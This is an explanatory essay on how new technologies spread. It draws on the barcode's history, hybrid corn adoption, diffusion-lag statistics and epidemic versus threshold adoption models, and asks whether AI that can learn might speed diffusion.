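# Human learning, diffusion and the pace of technological change, and whether AI could alter it

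## What sets the pace of technological change

Technological change is the process by which people find new ways of making and doing things and bring them into common use. It usually takes decades. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) estimates that an average of 41 years pass between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Some of that time is spent on research and engineering. Much of the rest passes while people hear about the technology, decide whether it is worth having, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. Artificial intelligence matters here both because it has to spread like any other new technology and because it can itself learn.

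### Four stages, and a barcode

Economists usually divide technological change into stages, based on distinctions that the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter drew in the 1930s. Invention comes first. Grubler, a historian of technological diffusion, defines it as the first demonstration that a proposed device or solution is feasible in principle. Innovation turns the invention into a product or application that people can use. Firms do most of this work, according to the Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy*. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the combined result of those decisions over time, together with the accompanying changes in organizations, laws and habits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply the same four terms to AI and argue that each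 stage has its own speed limit.

Any of the four can be the slowest, and for the supermarket barcode each of them was at different times. Gerena (2014), in *Reading Between the Lines*, dates the idea of automating the checkout to the 1930s, but nobody pursued it until the late 1940s, when the head of a Philadelphia retailer put the problem to two graduate students, Bernard Silver and Joseph Woodland. Woodland was drawing lines in the sand on a beach when he realized that thick and thin lines could carry information much as dots and dashes do in Morse code. In 1949 the pair filed for a patent on a version made of concentric circles, but no machine could read it reliably. Woodland joined IBM two years later and failed to interest the company in the patent, which ended up with the electronics firm RCA. By Grubler's definition, the barcode arguably remained half-invented for most of twenty years.

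By about 1970 several manufacturers were working on scanners, and the obstacle had become getting the industry to agree on a product code. Every food manufacturer and grocery chain had its own way of numbering products. Manufacturers wanted a ten-digit code that would include the item numbers they already used, while retailers wanted five digits, which a cashier could key in faster. Working groups met through the 1960s without reaching agreement. In August 1970 a committee of ten senior executives with the authority to commit their companies took over, and they settled on a ten-digit number in seven months. Choosing the printed symbol took another two years of testing. The committee announced the symbol in April 1973, and in June 1974 a supermarket in Troy, Ohio, began to scan groceries at the checkout.

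A working scanning system was now on sale, but hardly any stores bought it. The consulting firm McKinsey had calculated that the system would pay only if manufacturers marked at least three-quarters of their goods and about 8,000 supermarkets, a quarter of the total, installed scanners. Neither side wanted to go first. Manufacturers moved sooner because registration cost them between a few hundred dollars and somewhat over $10,000, while an early scanning system for a large store cost around $300,000 in 1982 dollars. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) cites a count from about 1976 of 4,412 registered manufacturers and 78 scanner installations. By then, six states had passed laws requiring stores with scanners to keep putting a price sticker on every item, which wiped out part of the saving. By 1984 there were roughly 10,000 installations, in about eight percent of American grocery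 stores, so scanning took about a decade to reach the scale at which McKinsey had expected it to pay.

Full diffusion took longer still. Scanners sped up checkout, but the larger change came when retailers used the data to manage their stock and big chains required barcodes from their suppliers. Kmart required them on every item from its clothing suppliers starting in 1983, and Walmart did so in 1987. Basker and Simcoe found that manufacturers' employment rose by about ten percent in the year they registered for a code and by another ten percent over the next two years. They think part of that increase reflects growing firms being likelier to register, and part reflects business taken from rivals that large retailers found harder to deal with. They also found that imports, which the 1970 committee had not been trying to increase, gained ground in industries where more domestic manufacturers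 had registered, probably because retailers with automated stock control could handle more suppliers, including foreign ones.

The stages overlap more than this account suggests. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, warn that models of innovation as a smooth, linear process badly misdescribe its causes, and the history of the barcode supports them. The first scanners did not lower stores' costs, and they sold mainly in richer neighborhoods, where shoppers valued a quick checkout. Stores with poorer customers held back until the 1980s, when manufacturers produced scanners that could read a wet or crumpled label. Engineers were still improving scanners while stores were deciding whether to buy them, and the improvements persuaded many stores to do so.

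### Productivity and general-purpose technologies

Economists measure the benefits of new technology mainly by productivity, which is how much an economy produces relative to what it puts in. The most common measure, labor productivity, is output divided by hours worked. A broader measure, total factor productivity, compares output with labor and capital together, so a firm does not look more efficient merely because it bought more machines.

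A new tool's effect on productivity depends heavily on how many firms use it. Suppose that one task takes up 10 of every 100 hours worked in an economy, that a new tool halves the time it takes, and that a quarter of firms use the tool. The saving is 10 × ½ × ¼, or 1.25 hours in every 100. If the tool improved until the task took no time at all, but still only a quarter of firms used it, the saving would reach its maximum of 2.5 hours. The original tool would save just as much if half of firms used it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out, among other things, new tasks that a better tool makes possible and firms that adopt it because it has improved. But it illustrates why a laboratory result has no effect on output until somebody uses it, and why Fink and colleagues can treat technical superiority and fast diffusion as separate matters.

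Some technologies matter to nearly every industry. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, named these technologies and identified three distinguishing features: many sectors use them, they have room to keep improving, and they make research in those sectors more productive. Each improvement in the core technology therefore prompts further inventions elsewhere. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The barcode spread widely but does not belong on that list, because it did only one job in the supply of goods to shops.

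That third feature explains much of the delay, because the value of a general-purpose technology lies largely in what people build around it. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops, and people had to think up the new kinds of commerce that the internet made possible. A general-purpose technology therefore has to repeat something like the barcode's history in one industry after another, with different products, standards and objections in each.

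*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) places AI in this class and compares its early history with those of its predecessors. For the personal computer, the paper dates the breakthrough to the microprocessor in 1971, the first usable products to 1977 and the mass standard to the IBM PC in 1981. The matching dates for AI are 2012 (the image-recognition program AlexNet), 2019 (the text-generating model GPT-2) and November 2022 (the chatbot ChatGPT). Both sequences took about ten years. The match is loose, because another historian could choose other milestones; few people outside the field ever used GPT-2, for example. The arrival of a mass standard is also closer to the start of wide use than to its end.

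### What people have to learn

People have to hear of a technology before they can adopt it. In the spring of 1971 two McKinsey consultants presented the proposed product code to dozens of groups of grocers and manufacturers, and members of the committee later toured the country to argue for it. They had to reach only one industry, where news spreads easily through trade associations and conventions.

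Potential adopters then have to judge the technology, usually on poor information. In the 1970s, store managers doubted that barcode scanners would earn back their cost. Consultants based their case for scanners on two savings that managers could check, fewer hours at the checkout and fewer hours spent pricing goods. They played down the gains from better inventory records because those were hard to quantify. Emek Basker, an economist who has studied barcodes, later described the changes at the back end of supermarkets as a revolution. Grocers had therefore weighed the purchase without counting much of its eventual benefit.

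People need practice to become skilled. In July 1974, a spokesman told Supermarket News that things at the Ohio store were "a little slow going at first while employees learned the system". Cashiers learn quickly, but a surgeon with a new technique or an engineer with a new design method may need years. This is partly because much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they cannot fully write it down and others must learn it by doing the work or watching it done.

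Reorganizing work is also a kind of learning, but a whole organization has to do it together. Before scanning, a retailer knew how many cartons of a product it had shipped to a store and little else. Afterwards, a manufacturer such as Procter & Gamble could follow sales of its shampoo at Walmart as they happened and adjust production to match. To do this, the two companies had to connect their computers, change who decided when to reorder, and learn to trust each other's figures.

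The slowest kind of learning is the training of the next generation. Schools and apprenticeships teach what their teachers know, and every newcomer has to learn it from the beginning. As a field advances, its students also have more to learn before they can add to it, which economists call the burden of knowledge.

Learning accounts for only part of the delay. A grocer in 1976 who understood scanners perfectly might still have waited to buy them because interest rates were high, the state required price stickers anyway, or too few products had barcodes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how individual users learn from changes in organizations and law, which often require many parties to act together. They observe that users tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutional change is much harder to forecast. Their example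 is American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone involved can see the drawbacks of keeping it, so more knowledge would be of limited help.

### Models, weights, training and agents

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The model contains layers of simple calculating units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. Because the weights are stored in a file, a developer can copy them exactly, which nobody can do with a surgeon's skill.

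Training sets a model's weights. A computer gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main phases. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses. Developers may train it further on material from one field, such as medical scans, or use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

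Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training, so answering questions does not alter them. Developers keep the model current by retraining it from time to time and connecting it to databases of recent facts. These updates differ from continual learning, the researchers' term for lasting improvement from the model's own experience on the job. Much of the argument about AI and the pace of technological change depends on continual learning.

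People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which developers build by adding an interface, filters and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has used the model GPT-5. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It has tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and it plans, acts, checks the result and plans again. An agent can file an expense claim, for example, while a chatbot would explain how to file it.

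In slides for a talk, Narayanan fits AI into the older scheme with an example for each stage. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. People who make simple apps with such an editor are early adopters, and Narayanan suggests that later adaptation might bring software that each person has tailored to themselves. Deployment, or making a capability available, falls between innovation and adoption and is easy to confuse with use. For example, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply in 2025, once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically and users no longer had to know that there was a choice.

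### The forecasting question

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are about invention. How soon the economy would change as a result is a separate question, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, calls the diffusion crux. The study cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The later date is unreliable, since it had been 2164 in the survey a year before. The wording of a question can also shift such answers by ten or fifteen years, but that would not account for most of the 69-year gap.

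Human learning may continue to set the pace of technological change. If so, AI laboratories could produce a much better model every few months while hospitals, law firms and building sites changed about as fast as their staff could learn to use the new technology.

AI systems may also come to do much of the learning themselves. A capable enough agent might find out what a tool is good for, learn to use it, and work out how a firm's procedures should change to suit it, so adoption would depend far less on waiting for people to do the same. Past lags would then be a poor guide, since they occurred when only people could learn how to use a new technology.

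Sarma and colleagues doubt that present data can distinguish between the two. Very quick uptake with small effects on the wider economy is consistent with both slow integration and the early years of a technology about to change a great deal.

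## How long technologies have taken to spread

Few countries recorded the year someone there first used a telephone or a tractor. Governments more often counted how much of a technology people were using, such as tons of shipping, kilowatt-hours of electricity or cars on the road. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn gathered such counts into a database, and the best-known estimates of how long technologies take to spread come from it. According to *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014), it covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years.

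Earlier researchers had usually measured the share of potential users who had adopted a technology, which tends to follow an S-curve. Data on that share are hard to collect, and a company with one computer counts the same as one with a computer on every desk. Comin and Hobijn's counts reflect both how many people use a technology and how much each of them uses it. For example, card payments per person equal the share of people who have a card times the average number of payments per cardholder. The S-curve fits such counts much less well. Comin and Mestieri report a poor fit in 53 percent of 3,921 combinations of technology and country.

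The easiest way to compare countries' use of a technology is to ask how long ago the United States used it as much as another country does now. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so it was 41 years behind. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) reports that in 1970 car use in 32 of 112 countries was no higher than it had been in the United States in 1908, when Henry Ford sold his first Model T. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), by the same economists, reports that use of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income per person does. Countries that lead in one technology also tend to lead in others, and the gaps between countries close by about 4 percent a year.

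### Working out when a technology arrived

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when technologies reached each country, which these comparisons do not show. It infers the date from the shape of the country's usage curve. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, it finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. It also calculates that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

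One way to estimate when a technology reached a country is to look at how quickly growth in its use is slowing. A technology arrives as a series of versions, each somewhat better than the one before. A country that has just begun to use ships with engines has only a few kinds, so each new kind adds a lot to what its fleet can do. After a century, one more kind makes little difference. Use therefore grows steeply at first and then more slowly. If growth is slowing quickly, the technology probably arrived recently, and if the curve of use over time has almost straightened out, it probably arrived long ago.

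In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used the shape of each country's curve to estimate when it adopted steam and motor ships. The American curve was already quite flat in the early records, which implied adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's curve was steeper, implying 1868, and Japan's was steeper still, implying 1901. The estimate for Nigeria was 1959. Fleet size did not affect the dates, so Japan's estimated start was later than Argentina's even though Japan had more tonnage.

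An adoption lag of this kind depends on an inferred date of first use, which can be badly wrong. Some countries' records are too noisy to show a bend, some begin decades after the technology arrived, and others were distorted by wars or decolonization. Comin and Hobijn dropped the least precise estimates and any that placed adoption more than ten years before the invention, leaving 836 of 1,278. In that draft, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35, because a minority of very long lags pulled the average up.

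### Adoption lag and intensity of use

A country can receive a technology early and still make little use of it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated two numbers for each technology in each country. A longer adoption lag moves the usage curve to the right, and a lower intensity of use moves the whole curve down. With simpler symbols than theirs, the equation is:

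log U = a + b + y + g·t + k·[0.3·ln(t − τ − D) − 0.7·(y − l)] + e

- U is the amount of the technology in use in a country in year t, such as the number of cars or the tons of steel made by a certain process.
- a stands for conditions that affect every technology in the country at once, such as how efficiently its economy runs.
- b is a constant for one technology in one country. The intensity of use comes from this term, after a correction for the lag.
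- y is the logarithm of the country's total income, since a larger economy uses more of everything.
- g·t is a steady trend that reflects improvement in the technology and is the same in all countries.
- τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since adoption. Its logarithm gives the curve its bend.
- y − l is the logarithm of income per person and stands in for wages, which make production with the technology more expensive.
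- k sets how strongly demand responds to productivity and cost.
- e is whatever the rest of the equation fails to explain.

Comin and Mestieri took the 0.3 and the 0.7 from outside evidence on firms' price markups and on labor's share of American income. They estimate D mainly from the logarithm, which rises as much between the fifth and tenth years after adoption as between the fiftieth and the hundredth. The bend is therefore easy to see early on and almost invisible later. Once it has faded, the remaining difference between two countries with similar incomes is mostly due to b.

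They estimated g and k mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and applied the results everywhere, which is a strong assumption. But when they let the bend differ from country to country, they could not reject a common value in 94 percent of cases.

Comin and Mestieri estimated an average adoption lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and an average intensity of use equal to 47 percent of the level in 17 rich "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan. The 47 percent average includes the Western countries, whose average is 100 percent by construction, although Comin and Mestieri present it as the figure for non-Western countries. Without the Western countries, the published estimates imply about 36 percent.

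Poor countries used to get new technologies much later than rich ones. That delay has shrunk, but the gap in how much they use a technology after it arrives is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Spinning machinery took 130 years to reach the average country, which then used it about 83 percent as intensively as Western countries did. Cars took 36 years and were used 27 percent as intensively. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together would have widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9. Much of the widening came from late arrival in the nineteenth century and from low use in the twentieth.

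Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, updated the same method in 2026. They added electric vehicles, wind power, solar power and three generations of mobile network, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, almost the same as before. They put developing economies' intensity of use at 53 percent of the advanced level, but this average again includes the advanced economies. Without them, it is about 43 percent.

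Adoption times also vary widely between technologies. Cars took 39 years to reach the average country in this sample, and personal computers took 14. Solar power, which Fink and colleagues date from the first silicon cell in 1954, took 56 years, longer than the telegraph. The ranking is different for intensity of use. The average country uses cars at about 24 percent of the advanced economies' level, personal computers at 50 percent and solar power at 81 percent.

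### Whether the lags have really shortened

Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Their table does not support the second figure. Only two of its 31 technologies, 3G and 4G mobile networks, date from after 2000, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years. The estimates for all technologies invented since 1950 average about 17 years, compared with about 55 for older ones, so the abstract probably gives the wrong date for the later group.

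A larger problem is truncation. Data that end in 2023 cannot contain a 40-year lag for something invented in 2009. Suppose that for two centuries every technology had reached new countries at an even pace over the 80 years after its invention, with an average lag of 40 years. Data ending in 2020 would give the correct average for a technology invented in 1900. But the average would be 20 years for one invented in 1980 and 10 years for one invented in 2000, because the data would include only the countries that had adopted it by 2020. Lags would appear to have fallen sharply even though diffusion had not sped up.

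In 2006, Comin and colleagues noticed that developing countries seemed to trail the United States by much less in new technologies than in old ones. They wrote that they could not tell whether this was real or a result of the short American record with new technologies. A country cannot be 40 years behind the United States in personal computers, for example, if Americans have had them for only 25.

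The choice of technologies also makes recent diffusion look faster. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri, studied only major technologies widely adopted in both rich and poor countries. An invention from 1850 could take a century to spread and still qualify, while one from 1995 had to spread in under thirty years. The sample therefore excludes slow successes only among recent inventions, although it excludes inventions that never caught on from every period. Fink and colleagues then discarded 43 percent of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, including 87 of 110 for second-generation mobile networks (2G).

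They also timed the newest technologies differently. They started the count for electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype in 1973, but started the counts for mobile networks from commercial launches, such as the opening of 4G service in Norway in 2009. The mobile counts therefore leave out the period between invention and innovation. They also include everybody within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The two-year lag for 4G is thus a measure of deployment, roughly the time between one country's launch and the building of networks in others.

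The short records also cause a problem because the estimated adoption date cannot be later than a country's first year of data. The equation uses the logarithm of the years since adoption, and only positive numbers have logarithms. For several recent technologies, the median lag is almost exactly the gap between the invention date and the start of the records.

| Technology | Invention date used | First year of data | Gap in years | Median estimated lag in years |
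|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 2010 | 37 | 37 |
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 |

Some of this match may be real, since agencies tend to start counting a technology when there is something to count. Wind and solar power do not show the match, but for these four technologies it is hard to know whether the estimates describe how fast the technology spread or when statistics began.

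Fink and colleagues do not correct for truncation or discuss it, though they warn that their results for technologies invented after 1990 rest on only 12 estimates from advanced economies. WIPO took more care with truncation in its *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026), which measures how fast technical knowledge crosses borders by how long a patent takes to receive its first citation from abroad. WIPO gave every patent the same five-year window and left out the most recent years, because their citations were still coming in. The average wait halved between 1970 and 2020. Equal windows would also make the adoption lags easier to compare, but they would miss any lag longer than the window.

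Truncation cannot explain the whole decline. Ships took an average of 119 years to reach a country, the telegraph 51 and cars 39, and all three have existed for well over a century, long enough for long lags to appear in the data. Ninety percent of the countries with usable estimates for cars had adopted them within 66 years. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and that this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. They also noted that usable records of older technologies are often missing for poor countries, where adoption was slowest, so the data understate both the old lags and the decline.

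WIPO cites a study by Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical household products introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than ten years to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed the change partly to rising incomes and to the kinds of product on sale, so the faster spread does not show that people had become quicker to learn.

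Adoption lags shortened between the early nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They probably kept shortening after that, but nobody knows by how much since about 1990. Much of the fall came from poorer countries catching up. Fink and colleagues estimate that when one invention came a century after another, its lag was about 70 percent shorter in developing economies and about 50 percent shorter in advanced ones. Lags in the quickest countries show no steady trend after the first steamships and railways. A tenth of countries had the telephone within about a year of its invention, cars within 12 years and personal computers within 11.

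### What the averages leave out

The average lag of 41 years mostly measures how slowly technologies reach poorer countries, because more than three-quarters of the country-technology pairs in Fink and colleagues' data come from outside the advanced economies. It is a poor guide to how long a technology takes to benefit the country that develops it. Nigeria's late adoption of motor ships, for example, raises the world average but did not hold back shipping in the United States.

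The adoption lag ends too early to show when a country benefits economically from a technology. For the barcode, the American lag would end at the first grocery scan in 1974 and leave out the slow spread that followed. Factories also had electricity long before they gained much from it. WIPO places generative AI at the end of its chart of falling lags because people in almost every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, but trying it is only a weak form of adoption. Intensity of use comes closer to measuring economic benefit, but Comin and Mestieri treat it as a fixed level for each country and technology, so it does not show how many years a country took to reach that level.

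The International Energy Agency has estimated how long a few energy technologies took, in individual leading countries, to go from prototype to first sale and from there to 1 percent of the market. WIPO reproduces these estimates in the summary of its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. Solar panels in Germany took 29 years to reach first sale and another 25 to reach 1 percent. LED lights in Britain took ten years for each step. The lithium-ion batteries in Norway's electric cars took 29 years to come to market and only six more to reach 1 percent, so quicker learning by drivers could have saved very little of those 35 years. A 1 percent share is far too small to affect a country's productivity.

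Genetically modified crops were slow to reach farmers, for reasons that had little to do with the farmers themselves. WIPO puts the average time from discovery to regulatory approval at about 16.5 years. Once modified cotton was available to them, American farmers took roughly ten years to plant it on 80 percent of their cotton land. South African farmers started later but reached the same share in five years, a difference WIPO attributes partly to a simpler approval process.

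## How people learn of a technology and decide to adopt it

Some people adopt a technology late because they have not heard of it or doubt that it works. Others wait until it is profitable, like a grocer who understood scanners but stocked too few products with barcodes. Either kind of delay can produce the same S-curve of adoption, so economists have needed other evidence to tell them apart.

### Adoption as an epidemic

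The standard explanation treats a new technology like an infection, which people catch from those who already use it. Let y be the share of potential adopters who have adopted. If people meet at random, a fraction y of the people a non-adopter meets are users, so the chance of catching the idea in any short period is proportional to y. Call the constant of proportionality b. The people who can still catch it make up 1 − y of the total, so adoption grows at the rate

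dy/dt = b·y·(1 − y)

Growth is slow at first because few people can pass the idea on, and slow at the end because few are left to receive it. It is fastest when half have adopted. Dividing both sides by y·(1 − y) and integrating gives

ln[y/(1 − y)] = a + b·t

where a sets the starting date. The ratio y/(1 − y) is the number of adopters for each non-adopter, and it grows by a constant percentage every year. Solving for y gives the logistic curve:

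y = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·t))

At 10 percent adoption there is one adopter for every nine non-adopters, and at 90 percent there are nine adopters for every non-adopter. The ratio has grown 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.39/b. If the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes ten years, b is about 0.44 a year, and at the halfway point 11 percent of all potential adopters are adopting the technology each year. With the same b, the earlier rise from 1 to 10 percent takes five and a half years. A technology can therefore look stalled for years even though word of it is spreading at its usual rate.

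Actual values of b vary a good deal. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, collect estimates of the time adoption took to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The average was 15 years across one group of 21 innovations, which implies a b of about 0.29. Steam locomotives took 54 years, which implies a b of 0.08. Hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years, depending on the place.

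In this simple form the epidemic can never begin, because with no adopters there is nobody to catch the idea from. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use, adds an outside source, such as advertising, from which people hear of a product at a steady rate. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, points out that if this is the only source, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from there. The slow start of the S-curve therefore comes from people hearing of the product from one another.

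The epidemic model also assumes that people adopt a technology as soon as they hear of it. Young (2005), in *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning*, contrasts this with learning, in which people adopt only when the results of earlier users outweigh their own initial doubts. The spread of hybrid corn in Iowa looks much more like learning.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines for several years and then crossing them. The resulting seed yields about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. It left the experimental stage in about 1927. According to Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, almost every farmer in Iowa was using it a little over ten years later, though some had started ten years or more before others.

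Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* describes how the sociologist Bryce Ryan sent a research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction about hybrid seed corn. Ryan and Gross published their main results in 1943, and much later research on diffusion follows their design. Plotted by year, the number of new adopters formed a bell shape, so the running total formed an S. Most farmers first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbors did more to persuade them to try it. The interviews relied on memories going back a decade or more, so individual dates are probably rough.

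Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn an average of seven years after first hearing of it, according to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 extension-service guide. Part of the delay was due to a shortage of good seed. Iowa's agricultural experiment station first distributed hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. But farmers were also unsure of the yield. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, notes that almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time. They tried it on a small part of their land, and first-time users planted a larger share only near the end, when nearly everyone around them had grown it.

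Ryan and Gross also compared early and late adopters by age, social standing and other characteristics. Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information* credits Everett Rogers with formalizing this line of work in his 1962 book, *Diffusion of Innovations*, which sorts adopters into categories. Rogers divided the bell curve of adoption dates at fixed distances from the average. The first 2.5 percent to adopt are innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, another 34 percent the late majority and the last 16 percent laggards. These percentages follow from where Rogers divided the curve, so they would be the same for any technology whose adoption dates form a bell curve. The categories are useful labels, but they do not explain why some people adopt later than others.

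### What profit has to do with it

The economist Zvi Griliches asked why some parts of the country adopted hybrid corn so much more slowly than others. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Three numbers describe each curve: when it started, how fast it rose and where it leveled off. The speed is the b of the epidemic model. Hybrid seed went from 6 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, which gives a b of about 1.

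Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late mostly because suitable seed was not yet available to them, though the delay had made them look especially backward. Parts of Iowa reached 10 percent adoption in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

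Griliches's main finding about the speed of adoption was that, once the seed was available, farmers took it up faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so a field that had given 40 bushels an acre gained about eight, while one that had given 20 gained about four. Across the 132 districts, adoption was about 48 percent faster where the old yield was twice as high, and about 36 percent faster where the average farm had twice the corn acreage. Together, the two measures accounted for 69 percent of the variation in speed.

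Griliches gave two reasons why profit should matter. People respond more quickly to a larger reward, and they need less evidence to notice a larger difference. A version of Young's learning model illustrates the second reason. Suppose a farmer expects hybrid seed to lose two bushels an acre and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 harvests. If the true gain is eight bushels, five harvests on neighbors' land bring the farmer's estimate up to zero, since 20 × 2 = 5 × 8, and a sixth makes hybrids look worth planting. If the true gain is four bushels, it takes ten harvests to bring the estimate up to zero. Farmers on poor corn land, where hybrids add fewer bushels, therefore have less to gain from switching and also take longer to learn that they would gain.

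Sociologists had put more weight on education, personality and social position. Griliches added an index of farmers' living standards to the state comparison and found that it made no significant difference. He acknowledged that in most of the country, areas with poor farmers also had poor corn, which weakens this result. The exception was the western edge of the Corn Belt, in western Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas. Farmers there were not especially poor, but their yields were low and erratic, and they too were slow to adopt hybrids. In parts of that region, hybrids leveled off at 30 to 60 percent of the acreage because they were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

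Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, returned to Griliches's question with later data and found that the Gompertz curve fit the spread of hybrid corn better than the logistic. The Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that rises fastest at about 37 percent of its ceiling, so the last farmers took longer to adopt than a simple epidemic model predicts. By then they were surrounded by users, so they had probably heard about hybrid corn and had some other reason to hold out.

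Corn seed is cheap to try, and a farmer can go back to the old kind the next spring, but a purchase of industrial equipment is harder to reverse. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) studied how quickly firms followed one another in adopting twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Most of the innovations required a large purchase of new equipment, as Fink and colleagues note. Griliches reported from an early version of the study that logistic curves again described the data well. Most of the differences in speed were associated with how profitable the innovation was compared with other investments and how much a firm had to spend to get started.

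Mansfield's results are usually counted as support for the epidemic model, because each firm's chance of adopting depended on how many others had already adopted. But the initial outlay also affected adoption, and the spread of information alone doesn't easily explain this, because a manager who knows what a new locomotive can do may still want to wear out the old one first.

### An S-curve with no learning in it

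The main rival to the epidemic model explains diffusion by differences among adopters. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls it the probit model, after a statistical method based on the bell curve. It is also called a threshold model. In this model, everyone knows everything about the technology from the first day. Firms differ in how much they would gain from it, perhaps because some are larger, and each firm adopts when its gain exceeds the cost.

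Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 a year to the average firm, and its value across firms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200. The machine costs $1,500 a year at first, and the cost falls by $50 every year. At the start, it is worth buying for only a few firms. Adoption speeds up as the cost nears $1,000, where most firms' values are clustered, and slows again when only the firms with the least to gain are left. The table compares the result with an epidemic that has a b of 0.44 and reaches its halfway point in the same year.

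| Year | Adopters in the epidemic model (%) | Adopters in the threshold model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 90 | 89 |
| 20 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

No real adoption data are accurate enough to tell these two columns apart. Griliches noticed that the logistic and the cumulative bell curve hardly differ over the usual range of data, and chose the logistic because it was simpler to fit. More generally, Young shows that a threshold model can reproduce any rising curve, given a suitable spread of gains and path for the cost. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the threshold model unless a researcher has measured the gains and costs separately.

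### Tractors and horses

Manuelli and Seshadri did measure them, for the farm tractor in the United States between 1910 and 1960. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Economists had long thought this change was too slow. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. An earlier study that Manuelli and Seshadri cite concluded that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one but had not.

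While the price of tractors held steady, their quality improved greatly and farm labor became more expensive. Manuelli and Seshadri related the price of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to its features, and the resulting index of quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half over the next four years and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses required more labor than tractors, so low wages had helped to keep horses competitive.

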